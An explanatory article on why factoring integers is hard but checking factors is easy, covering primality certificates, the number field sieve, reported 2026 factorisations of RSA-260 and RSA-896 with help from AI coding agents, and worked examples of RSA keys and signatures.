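# Finding and checking a factorisation, and what the gap offers for checking AI answers

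## Why finding factors is hard and checking them is easy

Integer factorisation is the task of breaking a whole number into smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. A number above 1 with no such breakdown is prime. Every other number above 1 is composite, and it is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from their order. Multiplying primes together is quick, but nobody has published a quick general method for recovering them from the product. The hardest case for known methods is a semiprime (a product of exactly two primes) whose primes are both large and similar in size. Yet once somebody produces the primes, one multiplication confirms that they give the right product, regardless of who found them or how. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets over an open network, developed around this gap. Computer scientists have since looked for similar checks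 on other hard computations, recently including the answers of AI systems.

The English economist and logician William Stanley Jevons described the gap in *The Principles of Science* in 1874. He asked readers which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799 and added, "I think it unlikely that anyone but myself will ever know." The answer is 89,681 × 96,079, and a modern computer finds it in a few milliseconds, according to the online encyclopedia MathWorld.

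You can check that answer by hand. In schoolbook multiplication, you multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two five-digit numbers need 25 single-digit products and some addition. Jevons wrote that the multiplication did not take him many minutes.

The simplest way to find the factors is trial division, which means dividing the number by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes until one divides it exactly. The search can stop at the number's square root, here just under 92,825, because two factors larger than that would have too large a product. According to OEIS's *Primes less than 100000 sorted lexicographically in decimal representation*, there are 9,592 primes below 100,000, and the smaller factor, 89,681, is roughly the 8,700th. Finding the factors by hand therefore takes about 8,700 long divisions, while checking them takes one multiplication. At a minute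 per division and eight hours a day, the divisions would take about eighteen days. Jevons's guess of "many weeks" for a good computer, which in 1874 meant a person who did sums for a living, was therefore roughly right.

Jevons was wrong that nobody would ever know the factors. The American mathematician Derrick Norman Lehmer presented them in 1903, and in 1996 Solomon Golomb showed that someone with patience could have found them in Victorian times. Golomb started from a method Pierre de Fermat devised in the 1640s. Since x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y), writing a number as a difference of two squares gives a way to factor it. The method starts with the first whole number x above the number's square root and checks whether x² minus the number is a perfect square. If it isn't, x goes up by one and the check is repeated. A post on the blog brainwagon gives the result for Jevons's number as 92,880²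 − 3,199², which the method reaches on the 56th try. Golomb reduced the number of tries by looking at last digits. Jevons's number ends in 99, so the last two digits of y² must be one more than those of x². For squares, the only possibilities are that x² ends in 00 and y² in 01, or that x² ends in 24 and y² in 25. That leaves only 8 of the 56 values of x to try. Holt, in *Cracking RSA with Various Factoring Algorithms*, estimates that the whole job would take under a couple of hours by hand, using arithmetic that mathematicians already knew in the 1800s.

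Jevons was right that finding factors is harder than checking them, but he greatly overestimated how hard one particular number would be to factor. He knew of no shortcut and concluded that none existed. That inference is risky, and cryptographers still partly rely on it, as discussed below.

### What happens with more digits

Ten digits is a small example. Multiplying two 130-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 130 × 130 = 16,900 single-digit products, which a computer does in far less than a second. To find the smaller of two 130-digit primes by trial division, a computer would have to try something like 10^127 primes. (Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, which for 130 digits means one in 300.) A billion machines, each doing a billion billion divisions a second since the Big Bang, would have done about 4 × 10^44 by now.

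If the product has d digits, the multiplication takes about d²/4 steps and trial division takes up to about 10^(d/2). Doubling the number of digits makes the multiplication four times as long and roughly squares the number of trial divisions. An algorithm runs in polynomial time when some fixed power of the length of its input bounds its running time. Schoolbook multiplication meets this definition with the power 2, but trial division doesn't, because the length of the input is the number of digits in N, and √N grows exponentially with the number of digits.

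People use trial division to find prime divisors of up to six or seven digits and faster methods to find larger ones, according to *Historical Background of the Number Field Sieve Factoring Method*. The number field sieve is the fastest known classical method for large numbers of no special form. It has made it possible to factor 260-digit numbers, but like trial division, it does not run in polynomial time.

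### Three claims and their checks

People use "factorisation" loosely for several statements about a number N, and the statements need different evidence.

One division is enough to check that p divides N. If it does, and p lies strictly between 1 and N, then N is composite. The limits on p are needed because every N is divisible by 1 and by itself. Here p serves as a certificate, a short piece of data that lets anyone confirm an answer quickly. It confirms that N is composite, but not that the factors are prime. For example, multiplication confirms that 18,848,997,157 × 18,848,997,161 is a correct way to split a 21-digit number, but the first factor is itself 13,729 × 1,372,933.

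Checking the claim "These are the prime factors of N" therefore requires a primality test for each factor as well as the multiplication. It is possible to tell whether a number is prime without trying every possible divisor, though Jevons thought there was no other way. By Fermat's little theorem, if N is prime and a is not a multiple of N, then a^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by N. Any other remainder proves N composite without revealing a factor. Repeated squaring makes the power quick to compute, reaching an exponent of 130 digits in fewer than 900 multiplications.

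Some composite numbers pass this test. The Miller–Rabin test, the standard refinement, also checks the intermediate squarings for a number other than 1 or N − 1 whose square leaves remainder 1, which cannot happen if N is prime. For any odd composite N, a randomly chosen a reveals that N is composite with probability at least three quarters. A composite number therefore has at most a 2^−80 chance of passing with forty independent choices, and PuTTY, a program for logging in to remote computers, repeats the test until the chance that its candidate is composite is that small or smaller. A slower method, which Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found in 2002, decides the question in polynomial time with no chance of error. It is thus easy to learn that a 260-digit number has factors, but nobody knows how to find one quickly.

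Someone who wants a proof they can pass on that N has no factor, meaning that N is prime, can use a method Vaughan Pratt published in 1975. For primes, it answers the question Cook raises about claims of absence in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, which is whether anyone has looked hard enough. The prover (the party that supplies an answer and the evidence for it) provides a number a and the list of primes q that divide N − 1. The checker confirms that a^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by N, and that a^((N−1)/q) leaves some other remainder for every q on the list. If both hold, the powers of a run through N − 1 different remainders before they repeat, and none of those remainders shares a factor with N. There are only N − 1 remainders apart from zero, so no number from 2 to N − 1 shares a factor with N, and N is prime.

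Jevons's smaller factor makes a convenient example. For N = 89,681, N − 1 is 89,680 = 2⁴ × 5 × 19 × 59, and a = 3 works:

| Power of 3 | Prime q removed from the exponent | Remainder on division by 89,681 |
|---|---|---|
| 3^89,680 | none | 1 |
| 3^44,840 | 2 | 89,680 |
| 3^17,936 | 5 | 47,908 |
| 3^4,720 | 19 | 72,022 |
| 3^1,520 | 59 | 22,931 |

The checker computes five powers instead of trying every possible divisor. Strictly, it also needs certificates that 5, 19 and 59 are prime, and certificates for the primes those rely on, but the numbers shrink so fast that the full set of certificates stays short.

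To write a Pratt certificate, the prover must first factor N − 1, which may be infeasible when N is large. Elliptic-curve certificates, the other kind Cook names, replace N − 1 with a number that the prover can keep redrawing until one is easy to factor.

### Easy checking as a definition

Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, classifies problems by differences like this one between finding and checking. It mostly deals with yes-or-no questions, so theorists restate factoring as the question of whether N has a factor greater than 1 and smaller than k. Little is lost in the change, because anyone who could answer that question quickly could find the smallest factor by halving the range with each answer, and 432 answers would be enough to find a 130-digit factor.

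P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class whose "yes" answers have certificates that a checker can confirm in polynomial time. The factoring question belongs to NP, with the factor itself as the certificate. So do many puzzles and many timetabling and routing problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

NP includes only problems whose answers are easy to check, so it gives no evidence that answers in general are easier to check than to find. Many questions have no known short certificate. One example is whether White can force a win from a given position on a chessboard of a thousand squares by a thousand. A claim that White can do so covers every reply Black could make at every turn, and no one knows how to compress that into something a checker could read. For some problems, checking an answer takes even more work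 than finding one, and these problems come up in the dispute over whether research on aligning AI systems is easier to check than to do.

Cook gives good examples of problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. Anybody can test a proposed solution to a differential equation by substituting it into the equation, however the solver found it. For some optimisation problems, a large computer can find the best solution and produce a certificate of optimality that a phone could verify. Cook also argues that a generative AI model's unreliability is tolerable if verifying an answer is far easier than generating one. That seems right, but the argument depends entirely on that condition, which someone has to establish separately for each task.

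### What nobody has proved

NP requires quick certificates only for "yes" answers, but factoring has them for "no" answers too. To show that N has no factor below k, the prover lists all the prime factors of N, with a Pratt certificate for each. The checker confirms that they multiply to N and that none is below k. Because a number has only one prime factorisation, N can have no smaller factor. The class of problems with quick certificates for "no" answers is called coNP, so the factoring question is provably in both NP and coNP.

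It is also the main reason few researchers think factoring is among the hardest problems in NP, which are called NP-complete. A quick method for any NP-complete problem would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. If factoring were NP-complete, every problem in NP would also have certificates for "no" answers, and NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists would be astonished by that, though they cannot rule it out.

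No one has proved that factoring is hard. Factoring is in NP, so a proof that it has no polynomial-time algorithm would also show that P and NP differ, which would settle the most famous open question in the field. But even if P and NP differ, factoring might still turn out to be easy. In 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for quantum computers, so the belief that factoring is hard applies only to ordinary computers. People believe it because many able researchers have looked for a fast method and not found one. This is much better evidence than Jevons had, since he had only himself to go on, but it is evidence of the same kind.

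Cryptography needs more than worst-case hardness, which means only that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, and those inputs could be rare. Someone who generates a key needs that particular key to be hard to break. Most whole numbers would be useless for this, since half are even and 88% have a factor under 100. Keys are therefore built from semiprimes, each the product of two large random primes, but some semiprimes are also easy to factor. Holt timed several methods on semiprimes of roughly 10 to 29 digits. Fermat's method was fast when the two primes were close together. The time taken by John Pollard's p − 1 method, where p is one of the two primes, depended heavily on the largest prime dividing p − 1 and hardly at all on the size of the semiprime. These numbers are tiny by cryptographic standards, but both weaknesses follow from the algebra and persist at any size. Jevons's number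 has both. Its primes differ by only about 7%, and p − 1 for the smaller one is 89,680, whose largest prime factor is 59, as the table above shows.

Cryptographers want one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical inputs. Multiplying two large random primes is the standard candidate. It remains unproven, since a proof that any one-way function exists would also prove that P and NP differ. Holt fairly credits Jevons with anticipating the idea. Jevons compared his number to a labyrinth that anyone can walk into and a cipher that anyone can write. His larger subject was scientific induction, which he considered the hard inverse of deduction.

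A one-way function alone is a poor way to send a secret, because the intended reader would find it as hard to invert as an eavesdropper would. The reader needs a trapdoor, which is secret information that makes the function easy to invert. In the RSA cryptosystem, the trapdoor is the two primes. Anyone can perform the RSA operation and the owner of the primes can reverse it, but as far as anybody knows, no one without the primes can feasibly do so.

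## RSA-260 and RSA-896, the record factorisations of September 2026

The belief that nobody can feasibly recover the two primes rests on people's attempts to do it. Many of the best-known attempts were on a list of semiprimes that RSA Laboratories began publishing in March 1991 as a challenge, with cash prizes for some. The company ended the challenge in 2007 and withdrew the unclaimed prizes, but people kept working through the list, and by November 2026 they had factored 26 of its 54 numbers. Two factorisations in September 2026 each set a record for the list. On 3 September Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, announced a factor of RSA-260, and sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a security engineer at the AI company Anthropic, factored RSA-896.

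The names are confusing because early ones count decimal digits and most later ones count bits (binary digits). RSA-896 has 270 decimal digits, only ten more than RSA-260. RSA-260 has 862 bits, so it is larger than RSA-768, as Cook points out in *New RSA number factored*.

### Two squares with the same remainder

Lu and Weis both used a method that grew out of Fermat's, rather than trying primes one at a time. Fermat's method needs x² − y² to equal N, but any multiple of N will do. This means x² and y² only have to leave the same remainder when divided by N, which is written x² ≡ y² (mod N).

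When x² and y² leave the same remainder on division by N, N divides (x − y)(x + y). If N is a semiprime and divides neither x − y nor x + y, one of its primes must divide x − y and the other x + y. The greatest common divisor of x − y and N is then a prime factor of N. Euclid's algorithm, a chain of divisions with remainder, finds that divisor quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

Take N = 1649, whose square root is a little under 41. The first three values of x above it give:

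| x | x² − 1649 | Prime factors |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 32 | 2⁵ |
| 42 | 115 | 5 × 23 |
| 43 | 200 | 2³ × 5² |

None of the numbers in the middle column is a square, so Fermat's method would continue until it succeeded at x = 57. But 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80². Since 41² ≡ 32 and 43² ≡ 200, multiplying gives (41 × 43)² ≡ 80². The product 41 × 43 is 1,763, which leaves remainder 114 when divided by 1649, so 114² ≡ 80². The difference 114 − 80 is 34, and the greatest common divisor of 34 and 1649 is 17. Dividing 1649 by 17 gives the other prime, 97.

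A computer needs a systematic way to find that the product of 32 and 200 is a square. A number is a square exactly when every prime in its factorisation appears an even number of times. In 32 × 200, the prime 2 appears eight times, five from 32 and three from 200, and 5 appears twice. The 115 can't be used, because 23 appears in it once and in neither of the other numbers. So the computer only has to record, for each number, whether each prime appears an odd or an even number of times, as a row of ones and zeros. It then looks for a set of rows that add up to an even number in every column. Once there are more rows than columns, linear algebra guarantees that such a set exists.

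To reduce the number of columns, the method keeps only smooth numbers, those whose prime factors all lie below a chosen limit. Finding enough smooth numbers is most of the work. Sieving speeds this up. For example, 5 divides x² − 1649 when x is 42, so it also does when x is 47, 52, 57 and so on, and the computer can mark all of these without doing a division for each.

The method fails if N divides x − y or x + y, because the greatest common divisor is then N or 1, neither of which splits N. For a semiprime this should happen about half the time, so people prepare several combinations. The team that factored RSA-140 in 1999 tried four, and three worked. For RSA-155, later that year, one in four worked.

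The quadratic sieve, a refined version of this procedure, was used to factor RSA-129. According to Willamette University's *Factoring Challenge Conquered*, the inventors of RSA had published that number and other challenge numbers in *Scientific American* in 1977 and offered token prizes. About 600 volunteers contributed computing time over the internet, and the effort produced the factors in April 1994. Arjen Lenstra, who took part, put the practical limit at around 130 digits in a survey he wrote a little later.

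### The number field sieve

The quadratic sieve needs smooth numbers roughly as large as √N. For a 260-digit N, these have about 130 digits, and smooth numbers of that length are extremely rare. The number field sieve gets its squares from smaller numbers. Hill, in *The Number Field Sieve*, describes it as faster than its predecessors for large enough inputs but harder to understand. The method has four stages.

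The first step, polynomial selection, is to find a polynomial f with whole-number coefficients and a whole number m such that f(m) is a multiple of N. An easy way is to write N in base m and use its digits as the coefficients. In base 11, 1649 is 11³ + 2 × 11² + 6 × 11 + 10, so f(x) = x³ + 2x² + 6x + 10 works with m = 11. Real computations use larger polynomials. The one for RSA-130 in 1996 had degree five and an m of 23 digits. Some polynomials produce smooth numbers far more often than others, so a long search for a good one is worthwhile. The pair of polynomials the RSA-155 team chose was about 13.5 times as productive as a random choice.

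In the sieving stage, the program searches for pairs of whole numbers a and b, with no common factor, that give two smooth numbers. With the polynomial above, the two numbers are a − 11b and a³ + 2a²b + 6ab² + 10b³. The pair a = −1, b = 1 gives −12 and 5, which have only tiny prime factors, so the program keeps it. The pair a = 3, b = 1 gives −8 and 73. Since 73 is prime, the program keeps this pair only if the smoothness limit is at least 73. Each pair it keeps is called a relation. Machines can sieve different ranges of pairs independently, so volunteers' computers and spare capacity in data centres suit this stage well.

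The next stage is linear algebra modulo 2, using the rows of ones and zeros described above. The program first removes duplicate relations and any relation containing a prime that appears in no other, then combines the rest into a smaller matrix. As before, it has to find a set of rows whose sum is even in every column, but now for both kinds of number at once. This stage is harder to spread over separate machines because each step multiplies the whole matrix by a set of vectors, and the next step uses the result.

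The square root stage turns the selected relations into x and y. The product of the numbers a − bm is a perfect square, y², so ordinary arithmetic gives y. Finding x requires a number field, a system of numbers built by adding a root of f, written α here, to the ordinary fractions. The second number in each relation comes from the element a − bα. Extra columns in the matrix make it very likely that the product of these elements is a square in the number field, and some technical corrections keep its square root in a usable form. The program computes that root and then replaces α with m. This is valid because f(α) = 0 and f(m) leaves remainder 0 on division by N, so equations about α stay true as equations about remainders. The result is an x with x² ≡ y² (mod N), and the last step is to take a greatest common divisor, as for 1649.

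### How the cost grows

The usual estimate of the number field sieve's running time is

exp( (c + o(1)) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) ), where c = (64/9)^(1/3) ≈ 1.923.

Here ln is the natural logarithm and o(1) is a correction that shrinks towards zero as N grows. The formula is not suitable for predicting a running time in hours, but it is more reliable for comparing numbers of similar size. With the correction left out, RSA-260 should take about 2.6 times as much computation as RSA-250. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team that factored RSA-250 in 2020, gave a similar figure, "roughly three times", in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*.

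Ten extra digits multiply the work of trial division by 100,000, so the number field sieve's factor of 2.6 is a large improvement. The sieve still does not run in polynomial time, because each doubling of the number of digits multiplies the work by a larger factor than the last. By the formula, going from 130 digits to 260 multiplies the work by about 2.6 million, and going from 260 to 520 multiplies it by about 300 million. Factoring a 2,048-bit number, the size of many RSA keys in use, would take about 90 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-260.

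The formula is also heuristic, because its derivation assumes that the numbers in the sieving stage are smooth about as often as random numbers of the same size. Experience supports this assumption, but nobody has proved it for the number field sieve. The benchmark for a proved running time has been the 1992 bound of Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance, which is roughly exp(√(ln N × ln ln N)) and grows faster than the formula.

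That may have changed. On 25 November 2026 Google released a paper by Cogentic, a system of AI agents, claiming to prove a bound with the same powers of 1/3 and 2/3 as the number field sieve. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reported that Google had not yet published the files needed to check the proof by computer, and that the result still needed examination. Even if the bound is correct, its constant is 105, compared with 1.923 for the number field sieve. Ignoring the smaller terms in both bounds, it beats the 1992 bound only for numbers of more than about 18 trillion digits. The result would matter as theory but would not affect the security of anyone's keys. It would also leave open whether a much faster method exists, since it is an upper bound on the time factoring takes.

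### Lu's factorisation of RSA-260

Lu published a technical account on 9 September, six days after posting the factor. The Czech technology site Root.cz summarises it. Lu used the number field sieve and a heavily modified version of CADO-NFS, an open-source program that the RSA-250 team had also used. He moved the computationally intensive parts onto GPUs, the graphics chips that now do most AI computation.

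The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one chip running for a day. Polynomial selection took 643 of them, sieving 3,813 (more than three quarters of the total) and linear algebra 467.

The search produced about 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct. Duplicates are normal because the search covers overlapping sets of pairs. After filtering, the matrix had about 656 million rows and 98.4 billion non-zero entries, or 150 per row. Storing every entry of a square matrix that size as one bit would take about 54 petabytes, but storing only the positions of the non-zero entries takes a few hundred gigabytes.

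Lu estimated the cost at about $414,000 at market prices, or roughly $3.50 per GPU-hour. He obtained the factors about two weeks after starting the main computation. He used spare capacity in Cognition's clusters and described the marginal cost as nil. It was slightly more than that, since a busy GPU draws more electricity than an idle one, but the run probably cost the company well under $414,000.

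The RSA-250 team needed far more hardware. Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, reports about 2,700 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), with 2,450 for sieving and 250 for the matrix, on tens of thousands of machines over a few months. If RSA-260 is three times as hard, it would have taken about 8,000 core-years with the same software and processors. Lu used 13.5 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of roughly 600 of those cores, partly because of newer chips and partly because of better code. According to Root.cz, Lu estimates that he cut the computation needed for sieving in practice about tenfold compared with the best publicly known work.

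Cognition's product is Devin, an AI agent that writes and runs software. Devin agents helped Lu write and optimise the GPU code, tune the parameters and organise the runs. Lu said the work involved no new mathematical attack on RSA. The agents helped him run a known algorithm more cheaply.

### Weis's factorisation of RSA-896

RSA-896 is 34 bits longer than RSA-260, and by the formula it should take 2.6 times as much computation. Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to help adapt CADO-NFS to GPUs and factor the number. Like Lu, he used idle machines. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026) reports that he used up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips. The computation took about 30 GPU-years over ten days, an average of about 1,100 chips running at once.

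That is 2.2 times Lu's total, compared with the predicted 2.6. The comparison is rough because the two runs may have used different GPUs, but there is no sign of an algorithm that breaks the usual trend.

| Number | Digits | Bits | Factored | Method | Reported computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 129 | 426 | April 1994 | Quadratic sieve | About 5,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-250 | 250 | 829 | February 2020 | Number field sieve | About 2,700 core-years |
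| RSA-260 | 260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 | Number field sieve on GPUs | About 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 270 | 896 | 19 September 2026 | Number field sieve on GPUs | About 30 GPU-years |

(A MIPS-year is a year's work for a machine that executes a million instructions a second. The table's units do not convert neatly into one another.)

The new factorisations took less time and fewer people than the previous record, RSA-250. Publications on RSA-250 list six researchers, several of them specialists in factoring, and their computation took months. In September 2026 two engineers at AI companies, each with a coding agent and access to idle GPUs, passed that record within sixteen days of each other. Lu then factored RSA-270, which is one bit shorter than RSA-896, on 12 November.

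Weis said that his result did not affect the much stronger 2,048-bit keys. The formula supports this, since it implies that factoring such a key would take about 35 billion times the work of RSA-896. But CoinGape's *Anthropic's Claude-Found Cryptography Breakthrough Won't Affect RSA, Says Nadim Kobeissi* reports that his earlier success contributed to the rumour, discussed below, that Anthropic had broken a 2,048-bit key.

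### What one division could and could not settle

Lu's announcement on 3 September was a 130-digit number followed by "divides RSA-260". He gave no method. Anybody could divide RSA-260 by the number in a program that handles long integers and see that the remainder was zero.

You can check the first and last digits on a pocket calculator. The factor Lu posted begins 4.3973 and ends in 581, and the other, found by division, begins 5.0287 after rounding and ends in 379. Multiplying the beginnings gives about 22.113, and RSA-260 begins 22113 after rounding. Multiplying the endings gives 220,199, and RSA-260 ends in 199. Many wrong pairs would pass this test, so only the full multiplication is proof. By the next day, PrimePages, a website that catalogues notable primes, had an entry for the larger factor. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) identified it as prime and credited it to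 Lu. Showing that both factors are prime takes the separate tests described earlier.

Working out how Lu had done it was much harder. He claimed, perhaps as a joke, to have used "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American called this dubious, but guessed that he had sampled primes at random and divided RSA-260 by each until one worked. That cannot have worked, because there are far too many 130-digit primes to try. The sieving behind RSA-250 searches for smooth numbers, but the article described it as a way of removing non-primes to leave primes to test. It also reported a Cognition engineer's suggestion that the work may have taken at least seven months, and said that Lu had "seemingly" used no AI, while noting conflicting accounts from Devin itself. Six days later, Lu said he had used the number field sieve for two weeks, with Devin agents helping throughout.

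These mistakes cast no doubt on the factors. The same article correctly explained that a single division would confirm them, so a reader who believed all its guesses about the method could still have been certain of the result.

Division confirms that the 130-digit factor is correct, but not how it was found. It could have come from a fast new algorithm, from an old one run on a great many GPUs, or from someone who had kept a copy of the primes when RSA Laboratories made the number. A fast enough new algorithm might put every RSA key in danger, an expensive run of a known one puts only short keys in danger, and a leaked copy would not be evidence of how hard factoring is.

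To tell them apart, people need other evidence. Cognition published its source code on 25 September, so others can run it on numbers they choose. Lu's later success with RSA-270 makes a one-off leak less likely. If someone released the relations, a few billion of them would also be strong evidence that somebody had done the sieving. Anyone could check a relation by factoring two modest-sized numbers, and as far as anyone knows, having the primes of N in advance doesn't help in finding relations.

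Even that would not establish how much Devin or Claude contributed. The accounts of their help come from engineers at the companies that sell them. There is no particular reason to disbelieve Lu or Weis, and coding agents could plausibly speed up work of this kind. But the evidence that they did so here is the engineers' word and whatever records they kept, which is weaker evidence than dividing the number by a claimed factor and getting no remainder.

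Asking for factors is most useful when someone claims a factoring method but has no result. In 2021 the mathematician Claus Schnorr claimed to have found methods that "destroy RSA". Hasnain (2021), in *Did Schnorr destroy RSA?*, endorsed a comment that if the claim were true, it should be practical to set new records, and that a convenient 862-bit challenge number was still unfactored. The only challenge number of that size is RSA-260, which stayed unfactored for another five years, until Lu factored it with the number field sieve. According to the comment, posting the factors would have lent credence to Schnorr's paper and encouraged more people to review it. They would still have had to read the paper to find out whether the method worked.

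## How the RSA cryptosystem uses the gap

The RSA cryptosystem, whose keys contain semiprimes like the challenge numbers, answered a question that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman posed in 1976. Published ciphers of the time used the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt a message, so two people had to share a key before they could write to each other in private. A thousand people who all wanted to write to one another would need 499,500 keys, one for each pair.

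Diffie and Hellman proposed splitting the key. Each person would publish one half, which anybody could use to encrypt a message to them, and keep the other half for decrypting. Nobody should be able to work out the private half from the public one. They also saw that the private half could be used to sign documents. But they had no function with the properties this scheme needed.

They did have a way for two people, conventionally called Alice and Bob, to agree on a secret over an open line. Suppose they publicly agree on the prime 61 and the base 2. Alice picks the secret exponent 7 and sends the remainder of 2⁷ on division by 61, which is 6. Bob picks 11 and sends the remainder of 2¹¹, which is 35. Alice then raises 35 to the power 7, Bob raises 6 to the power 11, and both get the remainder 44, because each has computed 2⁷⁷. An eavesdropper who sees only 6 and 35 has to recover one of the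 exponents, and nobody has published a feasible way to do that when the prime is large and well chosen. The exchange gives Alice and Bob a shared key, but it needs both to take part and produces no signatures.

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent about a year looking for the missing function. Rivest and Shamir proposed most of the candidates, and Adleman looked for flaws. In April 1977 Rivest found the one now known by their initials, RSA. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had described a similar system in an internal document in 1973. The agency kept it secret until 1997 and, as far as the public record shows, never used it.

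### A key small enough to follow by hand

Alice makes a key as follows.

1. She picks two primes, p = 61 and q = 53, and multiplies them to get n = 3233.
2. She computes (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60 × 52 = 3120.
3. She picks a public exponent e that shares no factor with 3120, here e = 17.
4. She finds a private exponent d such that e × d leaves remainder 1 on division by 3120.

The last step uses Euclid's algorithm to find d. Dividing repeatedly gives 3120 = 183 × 17 + 9, then 17 = 9 + 8, then 9 = 8 + 1. Substituting back gives 1 = 2 × 3120 − 367 × 17. So −367 would work as d, and adding 3120 gives the positive value d = 2753. As a check, 17 × 2753 = 46,801, which is 15 × 3120 + 1.

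Alice publishes n and e and keeps d, p and q to herself. To send her the message 65, Bob computes the remainder of 65¹⁷ on division by 3233. He gets there by squaring:

| Power of 65 | Remainder on division by 3233 |
|---|---|
| 65² | 992 |
| 65⁴ | 1232 |
| 65⁸ | 1547 |
| 65¹⁶ | 789 |
| 65¹⁷ | 2790 |

Bob sends 2790. Alice raises it to the power 2753, which takes 15 multiplications by the same method, and the remainder is 65.

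Decryption works because of Fermat's little theorem, the basis of the primality test described earlier. Alice's result is 65 raised to the power 17 × 2753, and this exponent equals 1 + 15 × 52 × 60. The 60th power of any number not divisible by 61 leaves remainder 1 modulo 61, so Alice's result leaves the same remainder as 65. The same argument works modulo 53, with exponent 52. (If one of the primes divides the message, the message and Alice's result both leave remainder 0 for that prime, so they still agree.) Alice's result and the original message therefore differ by a multiple of both 61 and 53, and so by a multiple of 3233.

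Most real keys have 2,048 bits or more, and e is usually 65,537, which is 2¹⁶ + 1. Encrypting then takes 17 multiplications. Decrypting takes about 3,000, because d is nearly as long as n.

Bob's calculation has a weakness. An eavesdropper who suspects that the message is 65 can encrypt 65 with the public key and confirm the guess by getting 2790, so easy checking helps the attacker here. Practical systems therefore mix random padding into the message before encrypting it. They also use RSA only for very short messages, almost always a one-off key for a faster conventional cipher.

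### Setting a problem from its answer

Alice starts with the two primes and multiplies them, so she never has to solve the factoring problem that protects her from an attacker who starts with only the product. The primes are her trapdoor, and with them she can compute 3120 and then d almost instantly.

Finding the primes is easy too. About one in 710 numbers around the size needed for a 2,048-bit key is prime, so a program that tries random odd numbers needs about 355 attempts on average for each prime. The Miller–Rabin test quickly rejects the composites. Making RSA keys is practical because recognising a prime is much easier than factoring a composite.

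This works because Alice chooses the problem. She doesn't care which semiprime she gets, as long as only she knows its factors. Someone who needs to answer an existing question, such as whether a bridge design is safe, can't start from the answer.

The primes also have to be properly random, and some software fails to ensure this. *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (Schneier, 2026) collects several cases. In 2022 the researcher Hanno Böck found keys on Canon and Fujifilm printers whose two primes were too close together, which made the keys vulnerable to Fermat's method. In June 2026 a search of public records found keys with regular blocks of zeros, some in expired certificates belonging to Yahoo and Verizon. People had used all of these keys as if they were sound. A badly built semiprime can look fine to its owner, and the public key includes no proof that the semiprime is hard to factor.

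### Signatures

To sign the message 65, Alice raises it directly to her private exponent, 2753. Her signature is the remainder on division by 3233, which is 588. Anyone can check it by raising 588 to the public exponent, 17, and confirming that the remainder on division by 3233 is 65. The check takes five multiplications.

The signature is thus the number whose 17th power leaves remainder 65. Alice can find it with d, and everyone else can check it. With a full-sized key, checking is as quick as encrypting, while forging a signature by factoring would take the infeasible amount of work estimated above.

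However, a valid signature does not prove that Alice saw the message. Bob can pick the number 2, compute 2¹⁷, find the remainder 1752 and announce that 2 is Alice's signature on 1752. He can also square 588, Alice's signature on 65, to get the remainder 3046, which is a valid signature on 992, the remainder of 65². In general, the product of two signatures is a signature on the product of the messages.

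Real systems block both tricks with a hash, a short digest that a public function computes from the whole document. Alice signs the digest, usually with padding. Bob can still produce a signature on some random number, but he would need a document whose digest is that number, and a good hash function makes such a document infeasible to find.

Even then, the check shows only that someone with access to Alice's private key signed the document. A thief with a copy of the key could produce equally valid signatures. The arithmetic also doesn't show that the key belongs to Alice. To establish that, web browsers rely on companies that sign statements about who owns which key, so users have to trust those companies.

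### Whether a break requires the factors

Anyone who factors 3233 can repeat Alice's steps and compute d, so factoring is enough to break RSA, but it is less clear whether breaking RSA requires factoring.

Finding the private key takes work equivalent to factoring. Suppose Eve learns that (p − 1)(q − 1) is 3120. Then p + q = 3233 − 3120 + 1 = 114. Since pq = 3233, p and q are the roots of x² − 114x + 3233 = 0, which are 61 and 53.

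If she learns d instead, she can compute e × d − 1 = 46,800. She raises a number such as 3 to that power, gets remainder 1 on division by 3233, and then keeps halving the exponent. The remainder is still 1 for the exponents 23,400 and 11,700, but at 5,850 it is 794. So 794² ≡ 1² (mod 3233), which gives her two squares with the same remainder, as in the factoring methods described earlier. The greatest common divisor of 794 − 1 = 793 and 3233 is 61. If 3 hadn't worked, she could have tried another number.

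But Eve may not need the private key if she only wants to read one message or forge one signature. She has to find the number whose e-th power leaves a given remainder when divided by n, knowing only n and e. Cryptographers call this the RSA problem. *A Bleichenbacher bit-by-bit oracle attack from partial message knowledge* (2026) gives the usual assumption that it is essentially as hard as factoring, though nobody has proved this.

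Michael Rabin published a variant in 1979 with a proof that breaking it is as hard as factoring n. His scheme squares the message instead of raising it to the power e, so breaking it means finding square roots modulo n. Suppose Eve has a machine that does this for n = 3233. She picks 65 at random, squares it and gives the machine the remainder, 992. Modulo 3233, 992 has four square roots: 65, 118, 3115 and 3168. The machine receives the same remainder whichever root Eve started from, so half the time it returns 118 or 3115. If it returns 118, she subtracts 65 and gets 53, one of the primes. Eve can therefore use a machine that breaks Rabin's scheme to factor n.

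The argument fails for RSA because each number has only one 17th root modulo 3233. If Eve raises 65 to the power 17 and asks a machine for the root, it returns 65, which she already knew.

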